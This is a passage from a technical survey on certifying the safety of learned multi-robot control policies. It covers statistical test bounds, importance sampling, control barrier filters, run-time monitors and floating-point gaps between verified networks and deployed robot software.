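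These trials show that the learned policies can work on physical machines, but there were too few trials to measure how often the policies fail. The published cartpole results cover six conditions per controller. If each condition was one independent trial, six successes would rule out only failure rates above 54%, at 99% confidence. The researchers also chose the conditions by hand, and the simulated disturbances didn't include a fan. Confirming the 1% bound on the physical cartpole would take 459 randomly chosen trials, or about two and a half hours of running time.

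Curcio and colleagues also tested policies that had passed verification only on the small initial region. One of the two cartpole policies failed to stabilise, and neither quadrotor policy completed the course in the manufacturer's simulator. They conclude that a large verified region is essential for transfer to hardware. A policy can therefore pass the 1% test and then fail in conditions the test didn't sample. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) reuses this training and verification procedure, again for single robots.

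### A certificate for one distribution of scenarios

The certificate for the cartpole covers starting states drawn uniformly from the ellipsoid, with the simulated noise. A building will produce a different mix of situations. The total variation distance d between the test and building distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. If the violation probability is at most ε in the test, it is at most ε + d in the building, so a 1% bound becomes 6% when d is 5%. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses this distance to bound how much a statistical guarantee weakens for one robot. Engineers seldom know d, and it doesn't cover differences in the physics, which need physical tests.

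For teams, the scenario includes the other robots. A test with three robots gives no bound for four, because the fourth creates encounters that never occurred in the sample. Mixing team sizes in one test gives an average, which can be acceptable even when one size is dangerous. Testing each size from two to ten separately, with 99% confidence that all nine results hold, takes 677 runs per size, or 6,093 in total.

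Which partners a policy is tested with matters as much as how many. Suppose five training runs each produce a policy for A and a policy for B. Testing only the pairs that trained together covers five of the 25 possible pairs. In the corridor, one run may have taught A to yield and another may have taught B to yield, so a pair from different runs could both wait or both drive on. *When Environments Shift* (2026) makes the general point that safety guarantees may fail when surrounding agents behave differently in deployment than in the calibration data.

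Simulators often draw each robot's sensor errors independently, which can hide failures with a common cause. Suppose the corridor robots collide only if both sensors miss at once, and each sensor misses 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, both miss in one of every 10,000 encounters. If every miss comes from low sun that blinds both sensors together, both miss in one of every 100, and more runs in the same simulator won't reveal the difference.

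After retraining any robot's policy, engineers have to repeat the test with new random scenarios. If they adjust a policy until it passes the same 459 scenarios, they may have fitted it to those scenarios.

### Sampling rare failures

Ordinary sampling needs many runs to measure a very low failure rate. For a walking robot that fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs, *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) calculates that observing 100 failures takes about 280,000 runs. At that failure rate, 50 trials on a physical robot would have a 98% chance of producing no failures.

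Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulator and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose a crash requires a sensor to miss three times in a row, with a 1% chance each time, so the probability of a crash is one in a million. If the engineer raises the miss rate to 50%, about one run in eight ends in a crash. The engineer then multiplies each crash by a weight of (0.01/0.5)³, or eight in a million, so the estimate is still one in a million on average. A few hundred runs can now produce that estimate.

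The altered simulation must be able to produce every kind of failure, so its distribution must give some probability to the whole failure region (*Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, 2025). An engineer who raises only the sensor's miss rate may see no crashes caused by lost radio messages, and the estimate will be too low. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) also notes that the method can fail when coverage is poor. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds bounds that hold for a finite number of samples and cites autonomous driving and aircraft collision avoidance as established applications.

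The method is harder to apply to teams. A run's weight is the product of the weights of its random events, so if the engineer alters one event per robot per step, the weight for five robots over 200 steps has 1,000 factors. A few runs can then dominate the estimate.

### Why a failed search proves little

Falsification searches where failures are likely and doesn't estimate how common they are. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) presents DisQ, a search method for simulated teams of two to six agents. Each agent's network estimates how much reward is still to come. Since the agents share a reward, their estimates should roughly agree. DisQ runs an episode only if the estimates at the starting state differ by more than a threshold, which happens for about 10% of starting states.

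The researchers counted an episode as a failure if its reward was among the lowest 5% or so under random testing. In a task where one agent tells another which landmark to approach, random testing found 1,250 failures in 25,000 episodes. DisQ, combined with a genetic algorithm that varies the starting positions of the worst episodes, found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes. The method was less useful in a three-agent task, where randomly chosen episodes that passed the DisQ filter failed less often (3.4%) than unfiltered ones (5%).

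Gross and colleagues also checked which failures the method would miss. They ran 5,000 random episodes in each of four settings (two tasks, each with two types of training). Between 78% and 94% of the failures began in states that DisQ would have skipped. In 63% to 85% of the failures in one task, a game in which a knight and a wizard fight zombies, the agents' estimates never differed by more than the threshold.

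A search that finds no failures may therefore have missed some by testing the wrong cases. A random sample with no failures supports a bound on the failure rate because an engineer can calculate how likely an unsafe policy is to pass. For a guided search, that probability is unknown, since it depends on whether the search signal leads to the policy's actual failures. For the same reason, the 23% failure rate among the selected episodes doesn't estimate the rate in normal operation.

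Low reward is also a poor indicator of safety violations. In a two-agent task with a shared network, collisions occurred in 22% of the failed episodes and 16% of the others, so a search for collisions would have to count them directly.

### Error margins for teams

Conformal prediction bounds the size of an error. Suppose A predicts B's position one second ahead, and an engineer records the largest prediction error in each of 99 missions. If the next mission comes from the same distribution, its largest error is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100. So there is at least a 95% probability that it is no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error. A can keep that much extra distance from B.

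Robots in a team exchange measurements and react to each other, so their errors within a mission are related. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, therefore treat the mission as the sample. They combine the robots' errors into one score per mission for each class of robot, such as ground or aerial. If one of five robots is allowed to exceed its margin, the score is the second largest of the five errors. A hundred missions give 100 samples, although they contain 500 robot errors.

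The method needs at least ln δ / ln(1 − α) missions to establish, with confidence 1 − δ, that the next mission exceeds the margin with probability at most α. This is the same formula as for violation-free runs, and it again gives 459 missions for α = 1% and 99% confidence. With exactly 459 missions, the margin has to be the largest score recorded.

Using a new margin creates a further problem, because it changes how the robots move and therefore the errors they make. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) handles this by collecting new data under each updated controller and recalibrating until the process converges. Cherenson and Panagou instead add an allowance before using the new margin. In the simplest case, with one class of robot, the new margin r must satisfy

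r ≥ q + κ|r − r₀|,

where r₀ is the margin used during the test missions, q is the bound calculated from those missions, and κ limits how much the score can grow per unit of change in the margin. If r₀ is 0.20 m, q is 0.30 m and κ is 0.5, the smallest valid margin is 0.40 m. Engineers have to derive κ from the robots' dynamics and algorithms. If κ is 1 or more in this example, no margin satisfies the condition, and the team has to return to a conservative starting margin that the engineers must already know to be large enough.

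## Safety filters that act while the robots run

A safety filter works while the robots run, whereas the methods described so far try to establish in advance what a trained policy will do. At every control step, the filter checks the action the policy proposes and, if the action is unsafe, changes it before it reaches the motors. The policy can be unverified or newly retrained, because the guarantee depends on the filter and on a model of how the robots move. Filters handle continuous positions and speeds, but otherwise do the same job as shields in discrete models.

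*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides a filter into a monitor that checks each proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the robot safe, and a rule for intervening. If the robot starts in a state from which the fallback works, and the filter rejects every action after which the fallback would no longer work, the robot stays safe for as long as it runs.

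### The barrier condition

Many filters use a control barrier function h, which assigns a number to every state of the robots. The safe set consists of the states where h is at least 0, and it must not contain any collisions. In every state of the safe set, the robots must also have an action available that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice multiplies h by a positive constant, also written α. The condition lets h fall quickly while it is large and more slowly as it approaches zero. At zero, h may not fall any further. If h starts at h₀ ≥ 0, then h(t) ≥ h₀e^(−αt), which is never negative.

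Suppose the two robots in the corridor drive towards each other at 1 m/s each, and each can brake at 1 m/s². A robot with speed v and braking rate a travels v²/(2a) before it stops, which is 0.5 m here. The robots therefore need a gap of at least 1.0 m when they start to brake. Errors or delays in sensing and braking would add to this distance.

A suitable barrier function is the gap that would remain if both robots braked fully from now on:

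h = d − v_A²/(2a) − v_B²/(2a),

where d is the current gap. If the robots accelerate at u_A and u_B (negative when braking), then

dh/dt = −(v_A + v_B) − (v_A u_A + v_B u_B)/a.

At 1 m/s, this equals −2 − (u_A + u_B). With α = 2 per second, the condition becomes u_A + u_B ≤ 2h − 2. The table shows each robot's limit if they share the braking equally and are still driving at 1 m/s.

| Gap (m) | h (m) | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) |
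|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |

The filter picks the permitted pair of accelerations closest to the pair p_A and p_B that the policies proposed, by minimising (u_A − p_A)² + (u_B − p_B)² subject to the barrier condition. Suppose the gap is 1.5 m, A's proposed acceleration is 0.5 m/s², and B's is zero. The barrier condition requires the sum of the accelerations to fall from 0.5 to −1 m/s², and the smallest change subtracts 0.75 from each. A then brakes at 0.25 m/s² and B at 0.75 m/s². If the equations of motion are linear in the controls, this kind of problem is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve fast enough for real-time control.

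### When only one robot runs the filter

Suppose A runs the filter but B's policy keeps B at 1 m/s. If A brakes fully from a gap of 1.0 m, they collide after 0.59 seconds, at a closing speed of 1.4 m/s. Braking earlier only postpones the crash, because B drives into A after A has stopped.

A has to reverse to avoid it. Changing from 1 m/s forwards to 1 m/s backwards takes two seconds, during which the gap shrinks by 2.0 m. A therefore needs twice the original separation and a clear path back to the alcove or the end of the corridor.

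Robots can avoid a collision by each performing half of the evasive manoeuvre. Barthel Sorensen, Black and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* that this works without a central controller as long as each agent assumes that all the others follow the same rule. Their own filter instead assumes that other aircraft are pursuers. It measures danger by estimating how soon another aircraft could reach the aircraft it protects if it pursued as aggressively as its speed and acceleration limits allow. In simulation, aircraft with this filter made up to twice as much progress between waypoints as aircraft with a distance-based filter, at half the collision rate, though some collisions still occurred.

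### Learning a certificate for a team

A certificate is a function that proves a system is safe if it has certain properties. In the corridor, the stopping-distance formula provides one. No general formula exists for robots with more complicated dynamics. For a system with few variables, a program can compute the largest safe set on a grid. With 50 grid points per variable, a five-variable model of one car needs about 310 million points, and a model of two such cars needs about 10¹⁷. Wang, Cohen and colleagues recommend learning-based methods for systems with many variables.

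*Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates* (2021) trained neural barrier functions together with the agents' policies. Bousias, Lindemann and Pappas (2025), in *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions*, criticise this approach for ignoring how the arrangement of neighbours changes and for not distinguishing cooperative agents from obstacles. A robot that confuses the two will either be too cautious around teammates or wait for obstacles to cooperate.

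*Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023) introduced a certificate based on a graph that links each robot to the robots and obstacles within its sensing range. A graph neural network can process any number of neighbours. In *GCBF+*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) then proved that a single valid certificate function, h, can certify a team of any size. Each robot computes h from its own neighbourhood. A neighbour's influence must fall to zero at the edge of the sensing range, so that h does not jump when a robot enters that range. If all the robots start with h ≥ 0 and always satisfy the barrier condition, the team remains safe.

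The theorem assumes a valid h, but training only approximates one. The training program samples states, labels them safe or unsafe, and penalises the network when h has the wrong sign or when dh/dt falls below the permitted limit. The theorem also requires the influence of distant neighbours to vanish completely, and the trained network met this requirement only approximately. Zhang and colleagues show that the neighbours' weights approach zero near the edge of the sensing range.

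GCBF+ also runs without the optimisation that makes a filter independent of its policy. One robot's barrier condition depends on another's action, so the robots cannot solve the optimisation problem separately. During training, a central program solves it, and a second network learns to imitate the solutions using only local information. After training, the robots run this second network, and nothing corrects it if it outputs an unsafe action.

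Zhang and colleagues trained with eight agents and tested with more than 1,000 in spaces without obstacles. In a separate setting, they trained with eight obstacles and tested with up to 128. With nonlinear dynamics in complex environments, GCBF+ succeeded in more than 55% of cases, compared with less than 10% for the 2023 version. In crowded two-dimensional environments, it succeeded in over 95%, compared with about 20%. A theorem about teams of any size might lead readers to expect a rate much higher than 55%, though success rates alone don't show whether failures were collisions or robots that never arrived.

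GCBF+ needs a simple hand-designed controller that steers each robot to its goal. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (2025) instead trains the policy with reinforcement learning. It also works in discrete time, where the barrier condition limits the value of h at the next step rather than its rate of change. This condition can be nonlinear in the controls, which makes a valid barrier function hard to construct even for robots with unlimited motor power.

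*Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025) introduces Def-MARL, which separates safety from performance by setting an upper limit z on the task's cost. For each z, training minimises the larger of the worst safety violation and the amount by which the cost exceeds z. The method then looks for the smallest z at which neither is positive. In the corridor, saving a little time could then no longer offset a small risk of collision, as it can when a single reward combines the two. The agents train centrally, but each can solve its own part of the problem afterwards. Across eight tasks in two simulators, Def-MARL had the best overall performance of the methods compared and satisfied the safety constraints. The evidence for its safety is experimental, since the method does not prove that a particular trained network is safe.

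### The drone flights

Researchers tested several of these methods on Crazyflies, miniature four-rotor drones. With GCBF+, eight drones swapped positions, and in other trials drones flew among static and moving obstacles and docked on a moving target. With Def-MARL, two drones kept a moving target in view by each covering one side of it.

In *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning*, Wang, Shu and colleagues (2025) placed eight drones on a circle one metre in radius and had each fly to the opposite side. They repeated the swap with large obstacles, including a moving one, although the policy had trained only with static obstacles. In another test, two drones flew around a long barrier. All the drones arrived without colliding.

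In these last tests, the policy used only information from each drone's neighbourhood, but it ran on a PC that sent commands to the drones by radio. The tests therefore did not show that eight separate onboard computers could run it. As with the earlier cartpole trials, there were too few flights to measure how often the policy fails.

### From a trained certificate to a verified one

A trained certificate has passed checks only at sampled states, so formal verification is needed to show that its conditions hold throughout a stated region. Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, note that the work on GCBF+ lacks this verification. Their own method trains a certificate, then uses Marabou, a neural network verifier, to search for states that violate the conditions. It adds these and similar states to the training data and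 repeats the process until Marabou finds no more violations.

The experiments used simulated platoons of vehicles that follow each other. Each vehicle has its own barrier function, but the condition on that function's rate of change also includes the values for nearby vehicles. A second part of the certificate, for liveness, shows that the vehicles converge to their intended speeds and spacing. Training and verification took about 37 minutes for three vehicles and two hours for six. The runs for 30 and 300 vehicles did not finish in the time allowed. Six vehicles was the largest platoon for which Marabou checked a certificate directly in these experiments, compared with more than 1,000 agents in the tests of the unverified GCBF+.

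Zhou and colleagues claim that the certificate for three vehicles also covers 300, because the larger platoon repeats the same structure. Their theorem, as written, doesn't support this claim. It requires matching each vehicle in the new platoon to a different vehicle in the verified one, which is impossible when the new platoon has 300 vehicles and the verified one has three. Correcting the theorem would require letting many vehicles share one counterpart and showing that the proof still holds.

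The result for the small platoon also depends on how accurately a neural network models the vehicles' motion. Zhou and colleagues measure the model's largest error on a grid of states and add an allowance for it to the conditions. The error could be larger between grid points, so a full proof would need to bound the error there too.

### When no safe action exists

A filter can fail if its barrier function ignores the limits of the motors and brakes. Suppose the corridor filter used only the gap, h = d. Its rate of change would be −(v_A + v_B), which doesn't depend on the accelerations, so the filter could not influence it by braking. At a gap of 0.3 m and a speed of 1 m/s, h would still be positive even though a crash was already unavoidable.

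A good barrier function can't help once the robots are outside the safe set. Suppose a gust or a sensor error leaves two robots 0.8 m apart, each moving towards the other at 1 m/s, so that h = −0.2. With α = 2, the condition requires a total acceleration of at most −2.4 m/s², but the robots can reach only −2 m/s², so the optimisation has no solution.

Conflicts between the constraints for different pairs of robots can have the same effect. Suppose A must brake at 0.5 m/s² or more to avoid B, but a third robot follows so closely that A can safely brake at no more than 0.3 m/s². A can meet either condition alone, but not both. Zhang and colleagues identify this as a general problem with filters that treat each pair separately.

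Zhang and colleagues account for motor limits when they label the training data. They run the current policy from each state for a fixed number of steps and label the state safe only if the robot stays safe throughout. In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026) instead call a state safe if at least one simulated emergency manoeuvre avoids a collision.

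When the learned barrier condition and the actuator limits conflict, their filter respects the limits and relaxes the barrier condition. Its optimization program therefore always has a solution, but the resulting action may be unsafe. On 200 simulated racing layouts not used in the design process, the planner had 12 unsafe runs without the filter and none with it. Zero unsafe runs in 200 gives an upper bound of about 2.3% on the rate of unsafe runs, at 99% confidence. These experiments involved one vehicle, so they don't test conflicts within a team.

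Another solution is to use a backup controller, which performs a known emergency manoeuvre such as braking to a stop. The filter simulates each proposed action followed by this manoeuvre, and accepts the action only if the simulation ends in a state where the robot can remain safe indefinitely. In the corridor, stopping is a suitable backup as long as both robots will do it, because they can remain safe by standing still. This approach needs no formula for h, but the simulation must run in real time and requires an accurate model of the robots.

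Engineers can also divide the task into layers by training the policy to avoid encounters between three or more robots and leaving encounters between two robots to the filter. This makes conflicting constraints less common, but the guarantee still has to cover cases where the policy fails to prevent these larger encounters.

### Deadlock and lost performance

Two robots that meet in the corridor can satisfy the barrier condition forever by standing still. A filter that changes actions as little as possible won't make either of them reverse, because both policies output forward motion and stopping is a smaller change from that than reversing.

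Bousias and colleagues built symmetry into the certificate and the policy, which can make this problem worse. Rotating the whole scene rotates their network's actions in the same way, so the network doesn't have to learn the same encounter separately for every direction. In simulation, it achieved better safety and task success than earlier methods. But when two robots meet in a plain stretch of corridor, B's view is A's view turned through 180 degrees, so the network must give both robots the same action relative to their own headings. Both advance, both wait or both reverse, although small sensor errors may break the tie by chance. The right-of-way rule described earlier avoids this by treating east and west differently, which a fully rotation-symmetric policy cannot do without extra information.

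Wang, Shu and colleagues attribute many deadlocks to filters that look only one step ahead. Their method, HJB-GNN, also learns the long-term cost of reaching the goal. It combines a goal-reaching term with a safety term. The safety term's weight is zero when the robot's preferred action already satisfies the barrier condition, and otherwise just large enough to satisfy it.

With GCBF+, one robot got stuck in each of two crowded four-robot scenes, and one hit an obstacle in a third. With HJB-GNN, all the robots reached their goals in all three scenes. HJB-GNN also did better than GCBF+ in simulations with 256 and 1,024 robots, especially when there were many obstacles. Its theorem that every robot reaches its goal assumes that a solution with finite cost exists. No such solution exists when two robots have to swap places in a corridor with no alcove.

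A filter can also reduce performance without causing a deadlock. In the platoon experiments, Zhou and colleagues' certified controller had a 12% higher speed-tracking error than the original learned controller, while the average time to collision rose by only 2%. A version that ignored cooperation did worse on both measures.

Engineers can adjust this trade-off by changing α. In the corridor, with both robots moving at 1 m/s, braking begins at a gap of 3.0 m when α = 1, 2.0 m when α = 2 and 1.5 m when α = 4. A filter that switches to emergency braking only at the edge of the safe set interferes even less, but Wang, Cohen and colleagues warn that repeated switching can make the robot move erratically.

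### Checking the model while the robots run

All these filters depend on a model of the robots' motion. In the racing study, a conventional filter based on a simplified vehicle model was unsafe in 29% to 35% of runs because the vehicle didn't move as the model predicted. A run-time monitor checks for such mismatches by comparing measurements with the model's predictions.

ModelPlex, a method developed by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, derives such monitors from a model that a theorem prover has already verified. Its model monitor checks whether the model allows the change between two successive measurements. A controller monitor checks whether the model permits the chosen action. A prediction monitor checks whether the action would still be safe if the system deviated from the model by a bounded amount. Because ModelPlex derives these tests by formal proof, engineers don't have to guess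 which measurements are consistent with the safety argument.

In the corridor model, full braking lowers a robot's speed by 0.10 m/s every tenth of a second. On a wet floor, the speed might fall by only 0.08 m/s. If each speed reading can be wrong by 0.02 m/s, errors in the two readings could explain a shortfall of up to 0.04 m/s, which covers the 0.02 m/s shortfall after one interval. A measured shortfall of 0.06 m/s after three intervals exceeds that limit, so the monitor triggers.

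The monitor's alarm may come too late for the robots to respond safely. With the weaker brakes, each robot needs 0.625 m to stop, so a pair that began full braking at a gap of 1.0 m will collide even though the monitor worked correctly. The robots could test their brakes before they enter the corridor and, if the test fails, limit their speed to 0.5 m/s, at which they need a gap of only 0.31 m. Engineers could also design the filter for braking at 0.6 m/s² from the start, which requires a gap of 1.67 m but leaves a margin in case the floor gets worse. Other responses are to stop the fleet or call an operator.

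A team also needs to monitor whether its members behave as the filter assumes. With α = 2, B may hold its speed until the gap is 2.0 m. That is also the last point at which A could escape by reversing, so A can't detect in time that B isn't running the filter. With α = 1, B must start to slow down at 3.0 m, which gives A at least half a second to detect it if B doesn't. However, the robots then slow down earlier every time they meet, even when both filters are working.

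## From the verified network to the program on the robot

Most of the proofs described so far treat policies, safety filters and monitors as mathematical functions that compute with exact numbers. On the robot, they are software that rounds numbers, reads settings from outside the network and waits for messages from other robots. The program can therefore behave differently from the verified network even if every weight is identical.

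### Same weights, different policy

Engineers often export a trained network to ONNX, a standard file format that lists the network's weights and operations, but the robot needs more information than that. In *From Festival Video to the Stage* (2026), which describes how a humanoid robot learned to dance, the exported file carries 11 extra settings, including the stiffness and damping of each joint. Changing one of these settings changes how the robot moves, even if the network stays the same. Before deployment, the researchers replayed the exported policy in a simulator through the same code that runs on the robot. This can catch export errors that show up in the replayed motion.

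*Motion Retargeting with Spatiotemporal Preferences for Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026) lists the settings for the R1, a humanoid with 26 joints. The network outputs one number per joint, and the software multiplies it by that joint's scale, which is between 0.15 and 0.825 radians. An output of 0.5 therefore means about 4 degrees at one joint and 24 degrees at another. The robot's motor numbering also skips five positions, so a program that numbered the joints consecutively would send some commands to the wrong place.

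Errors in the inputs can also go unnoticed. If a policy trained on images in red-green-blue order receives them in blue-green-red order, an orange cone looks blue, and the program reports no fault. *XPolicyLab* (2026), a platform for testing and deploying robot policies, decodes all images in one place to prevent this.

*Same Weights, Different Robot* (2026) examines policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. It concludes that changing the statistics used to convert a network's outputs into physical units changes the policy that the robot executes. It recommends recording these statistics in a manifest, along with a fingerprint of the weights, the control frequency and the duration of each action. A mismatch between the manifest and the robot's setup is strong evidence that the robot is running the wrong policy, but a match rules out only this type of error.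 Engineers can also include the conversion in the proof, because scaling is linear and a verifier can treat it as one more layer of the network.

Quantisation changes the weights by storing them with fewer bits to save memory and computing time. If 255 evenly spaced levels cover the range from −1 to 1, each weight moves by up to 0.004. A node with 100 inputs between 0 and 1 can then be wrong by up to 0.4, so engineers should verify the quantised network instead of the original.

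They can also test whether an exported program still chooses the same actions. Suppose the program agrees with the verified network in 460,000 states, each drawn at random from a separate simulated episode. Then, with 99% confidence, the program and the network disagree in at most 0.001% of decisions. Two robots make 100 decisions in a 50-step corridor episode, so the export adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the probability of a collision. The test takes little computation for a small network, but the guarantee for the exported program is then a statistical bound rather than a proof that covers every case.

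### When rounding changes the action

Suppose A stands in cell 5 facing B in cell 6, and A's computer keeps four significant digits after each calculation. The network's score for "forward" is 2.001. Its score for "wait" is 2.000 plus four contributions of 0.0004 each.

| Calculation | Score for "wait" | Chosen action |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.0016 | wait |
| Rounded, largest number first | 2.000 | forward |
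| Rounded, smallest numbers first | 2.002 | wait |

If the program starts with the largest number, it computes 2.0004 and rounds it to 2.000. Rounding removes the other three contributions in the same way. A then drives into B, although a verifier has correctly proved that A waits when the network is computed with exact arithmetic.

Most networks use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have about seven significant digits, so two scores must be much closer before rounding can swap them. The order of the additions can still change the result. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that an ONNX file doesn't fix that order, so two computers can run the same file and get different results. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026), a study of computers that combine their results without a central authority,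 reports a small test in which 39 of 45 sums changed when the program added the numbers in a different order.

Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that such differences can invalidate a verifier's results. For several implementations of the same image classifier, they found images that the verifier had declared safe from small changes but that the running program classified differently after a small change.

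A near tie between two actions' scores is harmless if both actions are safe. In a proof, engineers can allow both actions whenever their scores differ by no more than the rounding error, then check the worst case. COOL-MC handles merged fuel levels in the same way.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two meanings of soundness. A theoretically sound verifier correctly bounds the output the network would produce in exact arithmetic, even if the verifier itself computes with rounded numbers. A practically sound verifier bounds every output the deployed program could produce, given its number format, its hardware and the order of its operations. None of the verifiers they tested was practically sound.

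Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic, the method behind bound propagation, covers the program's output if it uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules as the program. If the order is unknown or varies between runs, a calculation based on one order may miss results from another. Sorting the numbers by size doesn't always produce the worst case, and they suspect that finding it is NP-hard.

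A verifier can avoid this search by assuming the largest possible error at every step. In the example above, rounding changes the result of each addition by at most 0.0005, so the total error after four additions is at most 0.002 in any order. A verifier that requires "wait" to lead by more than 0.002 would reject the lead of 0.0006. It would also reject some decisions that rounding could never change.

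Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, uses an error bound of this kind for image classifiers. The goal is to prove that no change to an image of size ε or less alters the chosen class. Let m be the lead of the chosen class over another class, and let L be a limit on how fast that lead can change as the image changes. In exact arithmetic, it is enough to show that m > Lε. Murray's check requires

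m > Lε + E,

where E bounds the effect of rounding for every image within ε of the original.

On four of five image classifiers, the extra term lowered the share of test images that were both correctly classified and certified by less than three percentage points. On the fifth, the share fell from 36% to 17%, though measuring the rounding error in higher precision beforehand raised it to 28%. With 64-bit numbers, the extra term did not lower the share, and with 16-bit numbers, the method certified no images.

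Murray also searched for false certificates from a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic. For normally trained 32-bit networks, the search found them only for changes of about two millionths or less, far too small to matter in practice. But someone who deliberately chooses the weights can cause false certificates for changes of ordinary size.

These results don't transfer directly to robots. Murray's theory covers only activation functions that a computer can evaluate without rounding, such as ReLU, so it doesn't cover the R1's networks, which use ELU, a function that involves an exponential. The theory also assumes that the computer rounds each operation separately, which some chips don't do. A proof assistant has checked the mathematics, but the program that issues the certificates is unverified. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN and Marabou assume exact arithmetic, so the platoon certificates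 that Zhou and colleagues checked with Marabou depend on this assumption.

Another option is to verify the program's source code. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 tasks involving neural network code written in C, with 15 minutes of computing time per task. On average, the tools returned the correct answer in 11% of tasks and a wrong one in 3%. For 296 tasks on policies trained by reinforcement learning, only one tool returned any answers, and it solved 80. The largest network in the benchmark had 170,000 parameters, while each of the R1's four networks has about 240,000.

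Translating the networks into C also changed some of the correct answers. For two of 208 properties known to be false of the original networks, none of the known counterexamples violated the property in the C program. The translation removed these known violations, but it could equally introduce new ones.

Engineers can more easily achieve practical soundness by fixing the conditions under which the program runs. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that language models gave bit-for-bit identical outputs when the type of graphics processor, the software versions, the number format and the number of inputs processed together stayed the same. The exceptions came from operations that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Some major library updates changed the networks' internal values by 1% to 5%, so a software update can invalidate a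 guarantee even if nobody retrains the policy.

Whole-number arithmetic avoids the problem for sums because the order of addition doesn't change the result, as long as the sums fit the available range. Jia and Rinard suggest quantised networks for this reason. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* adds that later nonlinear calculations need whole-number arithmetic too, so rounding only the inputs to a fixed grid is not enough.

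### Steps, clocks and messages

In a Dec-POMDP, all the robots act at the same moment, but physical robots have separate clocks and take different amounts of time to complete a move.

The right-of-way rule for the corridor fails without simultaneous steps. Suppose A is in cell 3 and B is in cell 6. B sees that cells 5 and 4 are empty and starts moving west. If the robots move in step, A reaches cell 4 as B reaches cell 5, and both stop because the next cell is occupied. But if A is faster, it reaches cell 4 while B is still leaving cell 6. A sees that cell 5 is empty and enters it, and the two collide even though both obeyed the rule at every decision.

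One remedy is to treat a moving robot as occupying both the cell it is leaving and the one it is entering. This works only if the other robot receives notice of the move before making its own decision. A model checker can test such a design by trying every order in which the robots could act, but this greatly increases the computation. Two robots that take five steps each can act in 252 different orders, and three robots in 756,756.

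Robots can tell each other about their moves by radio, but the network may lose messages. Suppose robot A announces that it will enter the corridor and goes ahead unless robot B objects. If the network loses 10% of messages, one objection in ten never arrives and A enters anyway. If A instead waits for B's permission, a lost message delays A but doesn't cause a collision, so this rule protects safety but weakens liveness.

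B may also need to withdraw permission in case A breaks down before entering. A time limit does this without another message, but it depends on both A's and B's clocks. Suppose the permission lasts ten seconds and each clock can run up to 1% fast or slow. A should start counting when it sends its request, because it doesn't know how long the reply took. After granting permission, B should wait 10.21 seconds on its own clock before entering the corridor. A's permission will have expired by then, but A must also have left the corridor or never entered it, so the proof needs a limit on how long A takes to get through.

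The messages travel through middleware, software that passes data between programs and machines. The R1 uses DDS, a common middleware standard. Its policy makes 50 decisions a second, while its motors receive 500 commands a second, so a proof about the policy has to account for what happens between decisions.

A formal check of the middleware should establish how old the data behind a decision can be. Suppose a queue holds ten position messages and the robot processes one every 20 milliseconds. When the queue is full, a new message waits about 0.2 seconds. If two robots are driving toward each other, each at 1 m/s, the gap between them shrinks by 0.4 m in that time, so the braking filter from the earlier example would need a gap of 1.4 m instead of 1.0 m. Keeping only the newest message removes most of this delay. A model checker can account for the queue and for lost, late and duplicated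 messages, but its result applies only to the middleware settings in the model.

### Generating the program from the proof

ModelPlex derives the conditions that a run-time monitor must check, and VeriPhy automatically turns them into a program, as *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains. VeriPhy starts from a model that engineers have proved safe in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion. It then generates a sandbox, a program that monitors the controller's decisions and the robot's motion. CakeML, a compiler proved correct, translates the sandbox into machine code. A chain of proofs connects the model to the machine code, so a programming error in between can't invalidate the guarantee. The guarantee still depends on the physical robot behaving as the model allows.

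*HELIX* (Zaliva, Zakowski and colleagues, 2026) translates a mathematical formula through five intermediate languages into LLVM IR, a low-level code that compilers can convert for many types of processor. An older, unverified program called SPIRAL supplies possible optimizations. HELIX checks each one before using it, so a mistake in SPIRAL can't produce incorrect code. The researchers demonstrate the system on a safety monitor for a robot.

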